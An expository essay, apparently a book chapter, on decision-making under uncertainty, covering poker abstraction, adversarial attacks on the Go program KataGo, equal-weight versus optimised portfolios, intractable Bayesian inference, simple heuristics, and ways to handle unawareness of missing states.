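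Waugh and colleagues prove that giving the player a more detailed view of the game never increases her loss if the modelled opponent has every option and all the information he would have in the real game. The solution is then the strategy with the best worst case in the real game among those her view permits, and a more detailed view permits more strategies. This is why, in the table, a player who prepared for an unsimplified opponent loses less than one who prepared for a simplified opponent, even though only the second knows her own card before the shared card arrives. In large poker games, however, a model with an unsimplified opponent is usually too big to solve.

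These are worst-case losses, which assume a perfect exploiter. Waugh and colleagues acknowledge that the team that had solved the largest simplified game generally won the annual computer poker competition. Its rivals there were not perfect exploiters. Waugh and colleagues expected large poker games to have similar pathologies but could not yet measure them. In their experiments, the most detailed models did better than the crudest, so adding detail is still sensible, though any single refinement may make the result worse.

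### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

A Go program trains on the exact rules of the game but simplifies the range of opponents it will face. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, in the hope that a program that gets good enough at beating its own copies can beat anyone. Idealised forms of self-play do converge on an equilibrium that nobody can exploit.

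Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could query the network but not inspect its weights.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass when the scoring rules for computer Go gave the adversary more points. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

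The researchers trained a second adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start.

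In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it regained much of its success after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was this official training, which by then had run for much longer. The second was an arms race of nine rounds, with a new attack and a new defence in each. The third was a new program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table gives the main results of both studies. The number of visits measures how much the program under attack searches before each move, and KataGo needs only about 64 to be superhuman.

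| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
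| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, from the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

Extra search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The defences also help somewhat. Any fixed attack is easy to defend against, and the separately trained adversary that beat the nine-round program at 512 visits nearly always failed at 4,096. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical, but nobody has yet shown this. When Tseng and colleagues published their study at the AAAI conference in April 2025, they still reported that none of the three defences withstood an adversary trained against it.

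The bound on an agent's loss from bad estimates explains how a program can be both very strong and fragile. In that bound, ε is the largest error in any state, and self-play mostly corrects errors in the states it reaches. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so its estimates in positions with rings can be wrong by almost the whole distance between a win and a loss while its average error stays tiny.

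A human has since beaten KataGo in an official match without tricking it in this way. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo won two games out of three in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap, though some analysts had suggested that a human might need six. In the deciding game he concentrated on territory and avoided fights. He remarked that the program takes no desperate risks when it is behind. That would make sense if it chooses moves as though its opponent were equally strong, since such an opponent would see through any trap. But three games is a small sample, and computer analysis gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the last one. He said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with that handicap.

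### Equal shares and optimised portfolios

An investor who wants to divide her money among N assets can solve her problem exactly with a method that Harry Markowitz published in 1952. She needs the expected return of each asset, a list μ, and a table Σ of the variances and covariances of the returns. If λ is her aversion to risk, she maximises w·μ − (λ/2)·w·Σw over the possible lists of holdings w. Without constraints, and with the remainder of her money in a safe asset, the best list is

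w = (1/λ) · Σ⁻¹ · μ

For 25 assets, the inputs are 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances, and she has to estimate all 350 from past data. The 1/N alternative puts an equal share of the money in each asset and needs no estimates.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this rule with 14 optimising models, several of which corrected for estimation error. On seven sets of market data, they chose each portfolio from past returns and tested it on the returns that followed. They compared the portfolios by Sharpe ratio (the average return above the safe rate, divided by its standard deviation), by the certain return an investor would accept in place of the risky one, and by the amount of trading required. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal shares.

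They also calculated that, with parameters typical of the American stock market, the basic optimising model would need around 3,000 months of data for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50 before it could be expected to win. Investors commonly use 60 or 120 months.

The reason is that returns are very noisy. Suppose an asset's monthly return has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. After 120 months, the standard error of its average return is 5/√120, or about 0.46 points. If 25 such assets all have a true expected return of 0.5% a month and move independently, the highest average return among them will be about 1.4% on average. The formula will give that asset a large weight because it favours assets with high estimated returns, including those whose estimates are high only by chance.

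The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has made the result famous as a warning that optimisation needs five hundred years of data. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, thinks the original research complicates this account. The five hundred years correspond to the 6,000 months needed for 50 assets, a figure that depends on how the simulation was calibrated. The research also found only that "none is consistently better", which is weaker than finding that equal shares win.

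Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in 2010 with *In Defense of Optimization*, in which they blamed the inputs. Expected returns estimated from a rolling window of five or ten years can be implausible, such as a lower return on shares than on cash. When they used longer histories, or made up plausible expected returns, the optimised portfolios usually beat an equal split among the assets. This is a good defence of optimisation, but it implies that an investor who optimises using recent data may do worse than one who ignores the data. The investor has to use judgement to decide to distrust the recent average and to choose plausible returns instead.

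*Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* proposes a compromise in which the investor estimates how volatile each asset is and ignores how the assets move together. For 25 assets, she needs 25 risk estimates instead of 325. Her model is wrong about the correlations, but she no longer acts on bad estimates of them.

### Approximate inference can be as hard as exact inference

A Bayesian would tell the investor to combine her data with everything else she believes, and to approximate where the exact calculation takes too long. This advice assumes that approximating is easier than calculating exactly, which isn't true in general.

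The standard model for such calculations is a Bayesian network, which gives each variable a table of probabilities that depend on the values of a few other variables. A network of 30 yes-or-no variables, each depending on at most three others, needs at most 240 numbers to specify the probabilities of over a billion possible states. Inference means finding the probability of one variable given observed values of others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that inference remains NP-hard even if the answer may be off by up to a fixed amount below 1/2. An algorithm that always answers "1/2" is never off by more than 1/2, so guaranteeing even a slightly smaller error is intractable unless P = NP.

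We can see why by using a hypothetical approximator to solve a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether a long formula in yes-or-no variables, such as "(x or not y or z) and (not x or y or w) and …", is true for any assignment of values. This problem is NP-complete, and no polynomial-time method for solving it is known.

1. Build a network in which every variable is a fair coin toss and one further variable records whether the formula is true.
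2. Enter as evidence that the formula is true, and ask for the probability that x is "yes".
3. If the approximate answer is above 1/2, the true probability is above 0, so some solution has x as "yes". Fix x at "yes". Otherwise the true probability is below 1, so some solution has x as "no", and x gets that value.
4. Add this value to the evidence and repeat for the other variables.
5. Check the finished assignment. If it makes the formula true, it is a solution. If it doesn't, there was none.

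With 30 variables this takes 30 queries and one check, so a fast approximator would make the puzzle easy.

The difficulty comes from the evidence. With no observations, an agent can run the network forward 10,000 times and count how often an event occurs, and its estimate will usually be within 0.01 of the true probability. But if only one run in a billion fits the evidence, it will have to discard nearly every run.

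Cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian have often answered the objection that their models are intractable by saying that the brain approximates. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij challenged this reply in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011). They studied the search for the most probable explanation of a set of observations. Finding that explanation is intractable in general, and so is finding one that is nearly as probable or one that agrees with it on most variables. They propose restricting the problems instead of accepting approximate answers.

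Several restrictions make inference tractable. If the network is a tree, an algorithm can pass summaries from branch to branch and finish in time proportional to the number of variables. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. With n variables, c values for each and treewidth t, exact inference takes on the order of n · c^(t+1) steps. For a thousand yes-or-no variables, that is 16,000 steps if t is 3, but over two trillion if t is 30. Finding the most probable explanation also becomes tractable if it is far more probable than any other. Dagum and Luby later showed that approximation is feasible when there are few observations and no probability in the network's tables is close to 0 or 1. For example, if each of three observations has a probability of at least 1/10 whatever values the other variables take, then on average at least one in a thousand simulated runs of the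 network will match all three.

These theorems concern the worst case, and most of the inferences people face may be easy. Kwisthout and colleagues can accept this, since they want a theory of the mind to specify which inferences are easy. The restrictions that make inference easy are less reassuring for an agent choosing a model. She can compute the right answer if the world happens to have a tree-like structure, but if she makes the computation finish by imposing that structure on a world that lacks it, she gets the exact answer to a different problem, much like the investor who ignores correlations.

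### The case for simple rules

In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton generalize from cases like equal shares, arguing that simple rules can predict better than methods that use all the information. With one such rule, take-the-best, a person judges which of two cities is larger using only the most reliable clue on which they differ, such as having a major football team. Their 2012 paper, *Are rational actor models “rational” outside small worlds?*, contrasts designing a soup can that uses as little tin as possible with designing a flight control system. Geometry gives the first problem an indisputable answer. The second involves operating conditions that no one fully knows, and Brighton and Gigerenzer doubt that "optimal" means much there.

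Their explanation is the trade-off between bias and variance. A method that learns from a sample can go wrong because its assumptions are false, or because the sample was unrepresentative. Averaged over the samples it might have received, its squared error in estimating a quantity is

expected squared error = bias² + variance

A method's bias is the difference between its average estimate and the truth. Its variance is how much its estimates scatter from sample to sample, so a method that ignores the data has no variance.

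Suppose the assets' true expected monthly returns vary around a known common average with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, while each asset's actual returns vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. An investor can estimate each asset's expected return using the common average (the simple rule), the asset's own past average, or a weighted mixture of the two. The table gives the expected squared error of each method, with the best weights for the mixture.

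| Months of data | Common average | Own past average | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.040 | 0.208 | 0.034 |
| 625 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 2,500 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The error of the common average is all bias and equals 0.2² = 0.04. The error of the past average is all variance and equals 5² divided by the number of months. The common average, which is the simpler rule, is therefore more accurate until she has 625 months of data, about 52 years. If the assets differed more, with a standard deviation of 1 point, it would be more accurate only for the first 25 months. Simple rules do well when data are scarce or noisy and the truth is close to what the rule assumes.

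All of this can happen in a small world. The investor in the table knows every possible state and lacks only the values of some parameters, and the same is true in the simulations of DeMiguel and colleagues. The trade-off shows that fitting everything to a small sample is a poor method, but a competent statistician with a complete list of possibilities would also avoid it.

She would use the mixture, which is the Bayesian estimate for someone whose prior has the expected returns clustered around the common average with a spread of 0.2. As that spread shrinks to zero, the mixture approaches the common average; as the spread grows without limit, it approaches each asset's own past average. If every asset has the same expected return and the same variance, and every pair has the same correlation, the optimal portfolio holds equal amounts of each. Someone who divides her money equally therefore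 chooses as an optimiser would if her prior made her certain of these equalities, whatever the data.

In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that take-the-best, and a rule that counts the clues on each side, are limiting cases of Bayesian inference with infinitely strong priors. In their simulations, priors of intermediate strength did better than both rules and ordinary regression. They conclude that, when computation is not a constraint, it is never optimal to discard information, though it is often optimal to give it little weight.

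Gigerenzer and Brighton can reply that the investor may not know the spread, which she needs to calculate the best mixture. If she believes it is 1 point when it is really 0.2, then after 120 months her mixture gives the past averages a weight of 83% and has an expected squared error of 0.144, more than three times that of the simple rule. She could put a prior on the spread and learn it from the data, which works well with many similar assets, but a handful of assets and ten years of returns provide little information about it. Anyone who knows that a rule succeeded can also easily find a prior that makes it look optimal. The table also assumes that returns keep the same distribution for centuries, which leaves out possibilities that nobody has listed.

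Reading the rule as a prior is still useful, because it shows what someone who follows the rule has assumed. An employee whose pension plan offers nine share funds and one bond fund will have 90% of her savings in shares if she divides them equally. If the plan offered five of each, she would have 50%, even though her attitude to risk and the markets were the same. Dividing equally spares her from estimating 350 numbers, but it leaves the most important decision, how much to hold in shares, to whoever chose the funds.

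## Worlds whose possible states cannot be listed in advance

The investor who compared equal shares with an optimised portfolio had a complete list of possible states and lacked only reliable numbers, but other agents have an incomplete list. Suppose the boat's owner finds water in the bilge every morning and blames a cracked plank, because the only other source she can think of is spray. On some boats the icebox drains into the bilge. If this has never occurred to her, the drain is missing from her model, which is different from having a low probability in it. Decision theorists call this unawareness. More wet mornings will not add the drain to her model, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the states she has listed.

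### Ambiguity, option uncertainty and missing states

Drechsler adds this case, which she calls state-space uncertainty, to ambiguity and option uncertainty. The boat's owner could face all three.

| Kind of uncertainty | What she lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | One probability for each state | The yard used bronze fastenings in some hulls and iron in others, and kept no record of how many |
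| Option uncertainty | One consequence for an act in a given state | She knows exactly which seam is open, but not whether a new sealant would hold for ten years or fail in a month |
| State-space uncertainty | Some of the states | She has never thought of the icebox drain |

She can often turn option uncertainty into ambiguity by splitting the state in two, as Savage did with the omelet, but then she has no basis for assigning probabilities to the two new states. She can't do this for the drain because she would have to think of it first.

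The kinds also call for different responses. Drechsler shows that an agent who dislikes option uncertainty, and who knows what will happen if she changes nothing, will tend to stick with what she has. So it may be reasonable for an owner to keep using the old sealant, even if the new one might be better.

It can be hard to tell from someone's behaviour which kind of problem she faces. In experiments with Ellsberg's urn, many people prefer betting on red, whose probability they know, to betting on a colour whose probability they don't. Some of them may be worrying that the experimenter will cheat, a state the official table omits, rather than reacting to ambiguity itself. Binmore reports that he and others found little dislike of ambiguity in experiments designed to rule out a rigged draw, and that merely asking people whether they trust the experimenter makes it stronger.

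### Is Bayesian updating the only rational way to learn?

Binmore argues that it is not. His argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Savage's axioms require an agent's decisions to be consistent with one another. They do not require her beliefs to be accurate.
2. Consistency is worth having only after she has examined how she would respond to every piece of information she might receive.
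3. In a large world she cannot carry out that examination.
4. So in a large world, Bayesian updating is not the only rational way to learn.

The second premise comes from Binmore's reading of how Savage thought people should arrive at a prior. Suppose the owner's first impression is that a plank has a 0.5 probability of being cracked. She thinks the bilge is equally likely to be wet or dry tomorrow. She feels she would raise the probability to 0.8 if it were wet and lower it to 0.4 if it were dry. These judgements conflict, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so she has to change one of them, perhaps by raising today's figure to 0.6. Once she has repeated this for every possible future, a single prior sums up all her judgements, and Bayes' rule merely saves her from remembering them separately. Someone who starts with a prior and skips this process also gets consistent probabilities, but hasn't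 done the thinking that makes them worth having.

If each of twenty mornings can be wet or dry, there are already more than a million possible futures. The owner also has to imagine futures in which she learns of things she hasn't thought of. Binmore points out that nobody would blame Newton for failing to consider that speeds close to that of light do not simply add.

A Bayesian can attack the second premise with a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. If an agent plans to revise her beliefs in a non-Bayesian way, a bookmaker who knows her plan can construct one against her. Binmore replies that this argument assumes she must always take one side or the other of any bet, and he doubts that any financier has ever felt obliged to do that. A large world also makes such bets hard to construct, because the bookmaker would have to plan for a discovery that he may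 not have thought of either in order to profit from the owner's change of mind about the drain.

The word "only" in the premise still seems too strong. The owner found a mistake in her judgements after imagining just two futures, so a partial check is useful. Binmore can concede this, because his conclusion requires only the weaker claim that consistency sometimes matters less than accuracy. Physicists accept this trade-off when they keep both quantum theory and relativity, which are inconsistent where they overlap, because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain.

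Binmore compares the believer in universal Bayesianism to someone who applies Euclid's geometry to the whole surface of the earth. Euclid's axioms imply that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. For a triangle with sides of one kilometre, the error is less than a millionth of a degree, so local measurements would seem to confirm the axioms. But a triangle that runs from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round it and back to the pole has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. A surveyor could not tell from the axioms alone where they stop being accurate.

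The comparison explains why the success of Bayesian updating in casinos is weak evidence that it works for careers or scientific theories. It is less helpful in showing what should replace Bayesian updating. Surveyors can measure a large triangle and mathematicians can supply the right geometry for a sphere, but nobody can measure as clearly how well an agent ought to learn. Binmore admits that decision theorists would first need some way to classify large worlds.

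### Reserving probability for the unknown

Bayesians often answer worries about the choice of prior with theorems which guarantee that enough data will lead an agent to the truth. As Binmore notes, these theorems require the prior to give every state a positive probability, and a state missing from the agent's list has none. The agent could try to include every state from the start, for example with a prior over every hypothesis that a computer program can express, which the next section covers. Otherwise she needs a way to add states to her list.

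The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that an investigator should include a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Suppose the owner assigns a probability of 0.54 to a worn seal causing her leak, 0.36 to a cracked plank and 0.10 to something else. A neighbour then tells her about shipworm, a clam that bores into wood. She can move 0.06 from "something else" to shipworm without changing the probabilities for the seal and the plank.

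A catch-all is hard to use before such a discovery. "Something else" does not imply how often the bilge should be wet, so she can't tell whether a wet morning counts for or against it. It also does not imply what will happen if she sails. Modica's agent, who trusts her model to a degree of 0.8, in effect gives the catch-all a probability of 0.2 and assumes that its consequences are neutral. That assumption is at least definite, but it is wrong if the hull has an undiscovered hole.

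The agent also has to decide how large the catch-all should be. *Large Worlds* (Huttegger, 2017) examines learning without a fixed set of categories. Some standard models of learning assume that the learner knows the possible states, acts and outcomes, and reinforcement learning assumes that she knows the acts and outcomes. Huttegger contrasts these learners with Richard Price's example of a person newly arrived in the world, who watches the sun set for the first time and has no idea whether it will return. Huttegger considers models that allow for such ignorance by letting the learner's categories change.

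An urn scheme that the mathematician Fred Hoppe described in 1984 gives one simple rule for open categories. If the learner has made n observations, and k of them were of a certain kind, then

P(the next is of that kind) = k / (n + θ)
P(the next is of a new kind) = θ / (n + θ)

where θ is a positive number that measures how much novelty she expects. With θ = 1, an owner who has traced six leaks to seals and three to planks gives the next leak a probability of 0.6 of being a seal, 0.3 of being a plank and 0.1 of being something new. The last figure falls to 0.01 after 99 leaks but never reaches zero. In a thousand leaks she would expect to meet between seven and eight kinds.

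The rule lets her prepare for new kinds of leak without being able to name them, but it assumes that the order of her observations doesn't matter and that new kinds become steadily rarer. A new harbour with its own pests would break both assumptions. She must also recognise a new kind when she meets it, and she won't if she blames a cracked plank for water from the icebox.

### Keeping the old ratios

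The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a different rule in 2013, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When an agent learns by Bayes' rule that some states are impossible, the remaining states keep their probabilities relative to one another. Reverse Bayesianism applies the same idea when she adds states. If P is her old probability function and P′ her new one, then for any two old states s and t with positive probability

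P′(s) / P′(t) = P(s) / P(t)

Suppose the owner has no catch-all and gives a worn seal probability 0.6 and a cracked plank 0.4. She then hears about shipworm and learns that it causes a quarter of such leaks in her harbour. She gives shipworm 0.25 and splits the remaining 0.75 in the old ratio, with 0.45 for the seal and 0.30 for the plank. This seems right, because hearing about shipworm gives her no evidence about whether seals fail more often than planks. She has to get the 0.25 from somewhere other than this rule.

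The icebox drain is a harder case. Before the owner hears of it, she considers two states, a cracked hull with a prior probability of 0.1 and a sound hull with a prior probability of 0.9. The probability of water in the bilge every morning for a week is 0.8 if the hull is cracked and 0.02, from spray, if it is sound. After such a week, the weights are 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for a cracked hull and 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for a sound one, so her probability for a crack is 0.08 / 0.098, or about 82%.

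She then learns that half the boats of this model have an icebox that drains into the bilge every night, so each of her old states splits in two.

| | Icebox drains into the bilge | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hull cracked | 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.050 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.040 |
| Hull sound | 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.450 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.009 |

The weights add up to 0.549, of which the cracked hull has 0.090, so the probability of a crack should fall to 16%. If she kept the old ratio between "cracked" and "sound", it would stay at 82%, and she might pay to repair a sound boat. The figure of one boat in two is new evidence, but just thinking of the drain would lower the probability even without that figure. If she guessed that one boat in twenty had a drain, her probability for a crack would still fall to 57%.

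The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have used cases with this structure to argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. In these cases, the new possibility explains evidence that had seemed to favour one old state over another. A defender of reverse Bayesianism can reply that the owner's old states were really "cracked, with no drain" and "sound, with no drain". Their ratio is 0.040 to 0.009, the same as 0.08 to 0.018, so she has kept the old ratio.

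This reply saves the formula, but the owner now has to decide whether a discovery adds states beside the old ones or divides them, and the formula does not determine which. An example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani shows how the new probabilities depend on the way the possibilities are described. A visitor believes that a tenant called Bob shares a flat with his landlord. She hears singing from the shower and considers the two men equally likely to be the singer. Then she realises that there may be a second tenant. If Bob and the landlord stay equally likely, the singer is now more likely to be a tenant than the landlord. If "a tenant" and "the landlord" stay equally likely, Bob becomes less likely than the landlord. She can keep both ratios only by giving the second tenant zero probability of being the singer.

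Karni and Vierø build states out of acts and consequences, so that a state specifies what each act would lead to. Two acts and two consequences give four states, and discovering a third consequence makes nine. Hammond's broader objection to this approach is that theories of unawareness usually presuppose a state space large enough to contain every model the agent might ever adopt, and therefore an analyst who could describe it. In his own theory, an agent may know that her decision tree is likely to grow, but neither she nor anyone else can draw the fully grown tree. She gives the end of each branch a subjective evaluation that sums up whatever may still appear there. This avoids the all-knowing analyst but gives her less guidance on what those evaluations should be.

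### Noticing persistent surprise

The owner learned about the drain from a neighbour. She can also find out on her own that her list is inadequate by checking how well her best hypothesis predicts what happens, though she can't learn what is missing this way.

Suppose she considers two hypotheses, a worn seal and a cracked plank, equally likely. If a seal is worn, the bilge will be wet on 10% of mornings, and if a plank is cracked, on 90%. The icebox is actually responsible, and the bilge is wet on 52 of the next 100 mornings. Every wet morning multiplies the odds in favour of the plank by nine, and every dry morning divides them by nine. With four more wet mornings than dry, the odds are 9^4 = 6,561 to 1, so by Bayes' rule she is now 99.98% sure that a plank is cracked.

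But a cracked plank should have produced about 90 wet mornings, with a standard deviation of 3, and she counted 52, almost 13 standard deviations too low. Her updating compared the two hypotheses only with each other, and the cracked plank fit her count slightly less badly than the alternative did.

One can express the same check as a measure of surprise. An observation with probability p under a hypothesis carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so an event with a probability of one half carries 1 bit and an event with a probability of one tenth carries about 3.3. If the plank hypothesis were true, her surprise would average about 0.47 bits a morning, but it actually averages 1.67. She should worry when her surprise stays well above the level expected under her hypothesis. A high average alone isn't a bad sign, since a fair coin always gives 1 bit.

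This also suggests a way to make a catch-all hypothesis usable, which is to have it assign equal probability to a wet or dry morning, for want of a better guess. It then fits the 100 mornings about 2 × 10^20 times better than the plank hypothesis does. Even if the owner had initially given the catch-all a probability of one in a million, she would now be almost certain that her list was missing something.

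The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in 2013 that checks like these are essential to good Bayesian practice but are not part of Bayesian updating. A strict Bayesian might say that the catch-all makes them part of updating, which is right if the agent chose the catch-all's predictions beforehand. If she invented the catch-all after seeing her model fail, she did the important part of her learning by some means other than updating, as Binmore maintains.

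The test needs many observations of the same kind, which the would-be politician will not get from one career. It also can't reveal a possibility that has left no trace so far, such as a rare storm. And an agent who checks a hundred features of her data, flagging any result that chance would produce one time in a hundred, should expect about one false alarm.

Grant and Quiggin cite their own result that an agent with limited awareness cannot know for certain that there are propositions she is unaware of. Here, knowing something means that it is true in every state she considers possible. But she can infer by induction from past discoveries that her model is probably incomplete, as earlier ones were. She may then have reason to modify expected utility or to add rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle.

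### Betting just after a surprise

An agent who has just discovered a new distinction may have to act before she has any evidence about it. Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, proposes a rule for this moment. Her old events keep their old probabilities. For a new event E, the lower probability is that of the largest old event contained in E, and the upper probability is that of the smallest old event containing it. She then uses the weighted average

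π(E) = (1 − α) · lower(E) + α · upper(E)

where α is between 0 and 1. A low α is cautious, because she then relies mainly on the lower figure.

In Binmore's example, a blind anthropologist from Mars sits at a roulette table where people bet only on low numbers, 1 to 18, or high numbers, 19 to 36. She gives each a probability of 1/2. Then a new player begins to bet on odd and even. Of the events she had already assigned probabilities, the only one contained in "odd and low" is the impossible event, so its lower probability is 0. The smallest one containing it is "low", so its upper probability is 1/2. Weighting these bounds equally (α = 1/2), she values a ticket that pays 1 on "odd and low" at 1/4, which happens to be correct.

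Binmore argues that α has to be 1/2, and a fair coin can show why. His version of Ellsberg's urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing white has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 2/3, so the probability of drawing another colour lies between 1/3 and 1. After a ball is drawn, the agent tosses the coin and bets on white if it lands heads and against white if it lands tails. She wins half the time whatever the urn contains. Her lower probability of winning is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and her upper probability is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/6. With α = 1/2 the rule values the bet at 1/2, as it should, but with α = 1/4 it gives only 1/3. Someone who dislikes ambiguity may object if the coin is tossed before the draw, because she then still faces an uncertain bet after the toss. Binmore assumes that the procedure makes no difference.

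The numbers π(E) are not probabilities, since they need not add up to 1. If the Martian learned of all 36 numbers at once, each would have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1/2. She would value a bet on each at 1/4, so the 36 values would add up to 9. Binmore accepts this and presents the theory as a stopgap until she has gathered more evidence. In his later paper, he finds a geometric average more attractive, partly because Bayes' rule then still works for updating the lower and upper probabilities. But a geometric average gives a value of zero to any event whose lower probability is zero, including a draw of white from the urn and "odd and low" at the roulette table.

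The extension is also hard to reconcile with Binmore's own argument. He allows that a surprise can reasonably lead an agent to reverse her view of which of two old events is more likely, but his rule keeps the probabilities of old events fixed. When the owner first hears of the drain, the rule leaves her 82% sure that a plank is cracked.

### When a limited model is good enough

States missing from an agent's model do not always matter. Grant and Quiggin describe the world using true-or-false propositions. Nature determines some of them, such as whether a severe hurricane strikes Galveston, and the agent determines others, such as whether she buys flood insurance for her house in Houston. She is aware of only some of these propositions. Grant and Quiggin give two conditions that together ensure that her best choice in the limited model is also part of the best choice in the full one.

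The first concerns utility. Let u₁ be the utility of the part of her life that she has modelled and u₂ that of the rest. Total utility must have the form

u = u₁ + u₂ + k · u₁ · u₂

for some constant k, within limits that stop good news about one part from reversing her preferences about the other. The second condition is that the events in her model are probabilistically independent of those outside it. If k is 0, she needs only the first.

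Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flood that would cost the homeowner $100,000, and insurance costs $20,000. Her utility for c thousand dollars is 1 − e^(−c/100), which meets the first condition with k = −1. She would pay at most about $15,900 for the insurance, so she declines it. She hasn't considered that the firm she works for might close, which would cost her another $100,000.

| What the homeowner has overlooked | The most she should pay for insurance |
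|---|---|
| Nothing | $15,900 |
| A 10% chance that the firm closes, independent of the flood | $15,900 |
| The firm closes exactly when the flood comes | $33,500 |

If the closure is independent of the flood, her limited model gives the right answer even though it omits a possible loss as large as the one it includes. If the same storm causes both, she should buy the insurance. Someone indifferent to risk (k = 0) would value the insurance at $10,000 in all three cases. If the homeowner's aversion to risk depended on her wealth, her utility would not have the required form, and even an independent loss could change her choice.

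Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent". The homeowner also cannot check them, because she cannot ask whether a flood is independent of something she has never thought of. An adviser who knows more could check them. Telling her about the firm may save her from a bad decision if the conditions fail, but otherwise it would only give her more to calculate.

### Does the problem count against Bayesians in particular?

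Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, in *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought*, go further than Binmore and hold that under radical uncertainty there are no probabilities for people to get right or wrong. One of their examples, from John Maynard Keynes, is the price of copper in twenty years. In their Conviction Narrative Theory, people facing such questions adopt a story that makes sense of their situation, use it to imagine where an action would lead, and act if the imagined future feels right.

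In *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, Greco (2023) argues that the theory's defenders apply a double standard. They reject probabilities because nobody can list all the outcomes and all the relevant evidence. But nobody can list all the possible stories either, and the theory explains how people choose among a few stories without explaining how the others were ruled out. If the theory's defenders can rely on unexplained rules of thumb to select the stories, Bayesians can rely on similar rules to select hypotheses. Greco connects this with the frame problem in artificial intelligence, the problem of how an agent finds a description of its situation that contains what matters and is still short enough to use. He thinks neither the theory nor Bayesianism is well placed to solve it.

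Johnson and colleagues doubt that people have probabilities for such events. They say that someone pressed for a number might make one up, but that it would have little to do with how she behaves. They may be right about the psychology, but a person who thinks in stories still needs a shortlist, and Greco's complaint was that the theory doesn't explain where that shortlist comes from.

Greco's reply is less effective against Binmore, who never claims that a rival theory works better in large worlds. He denies only that Bayesian updating is the one rational way to learn in them, and it could be one of several even if every theory requires a shortlist. He also does not object when a statistician defends her prior by pointing out that similar priors have worked well in similar problems.

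Bayesian methods still apply to many problems. Grant and Quiggin expect a sensible agent to use them on particular subproblems for which she judges that she has a well-defined prior. Sometimes she can create such a subproblem. The boat's owner can stop arguing about the water in the bilge, lift the boat out and have a surveyor inspect the planks. His report hardly depends on whether the bilge water came from spray, the icebox or a source nobody has thought of, so she can update on it in the ordinary way if she knows how often surveyors miss a crack.

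An agent can be wrong to judge that a subproblem is separate. Binmore's main example of a surprise in a large world is the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008. Many models of mortgage securities relied on data from decades in which American house prices had not fallen nationwide, and so treated defaults in different regions as largely separate. When five regions each have a 10% chance of a slump, the chance that all five slump together is 1 in 100,000 if the slumps are independent, but can be as high as 1 in 10 if they have a common cause.

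## Priors that cover every computable world

The boat's owner had to hear about the icebox drain from a neighbour because it was missing from her list of possibilities. She could have avoided this kind of unawareness by starting with a list of everything that might make a bilge wet. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed such a list, containing every computer program and so every world whose behaviour a program can reproduce.

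### A weight for every program

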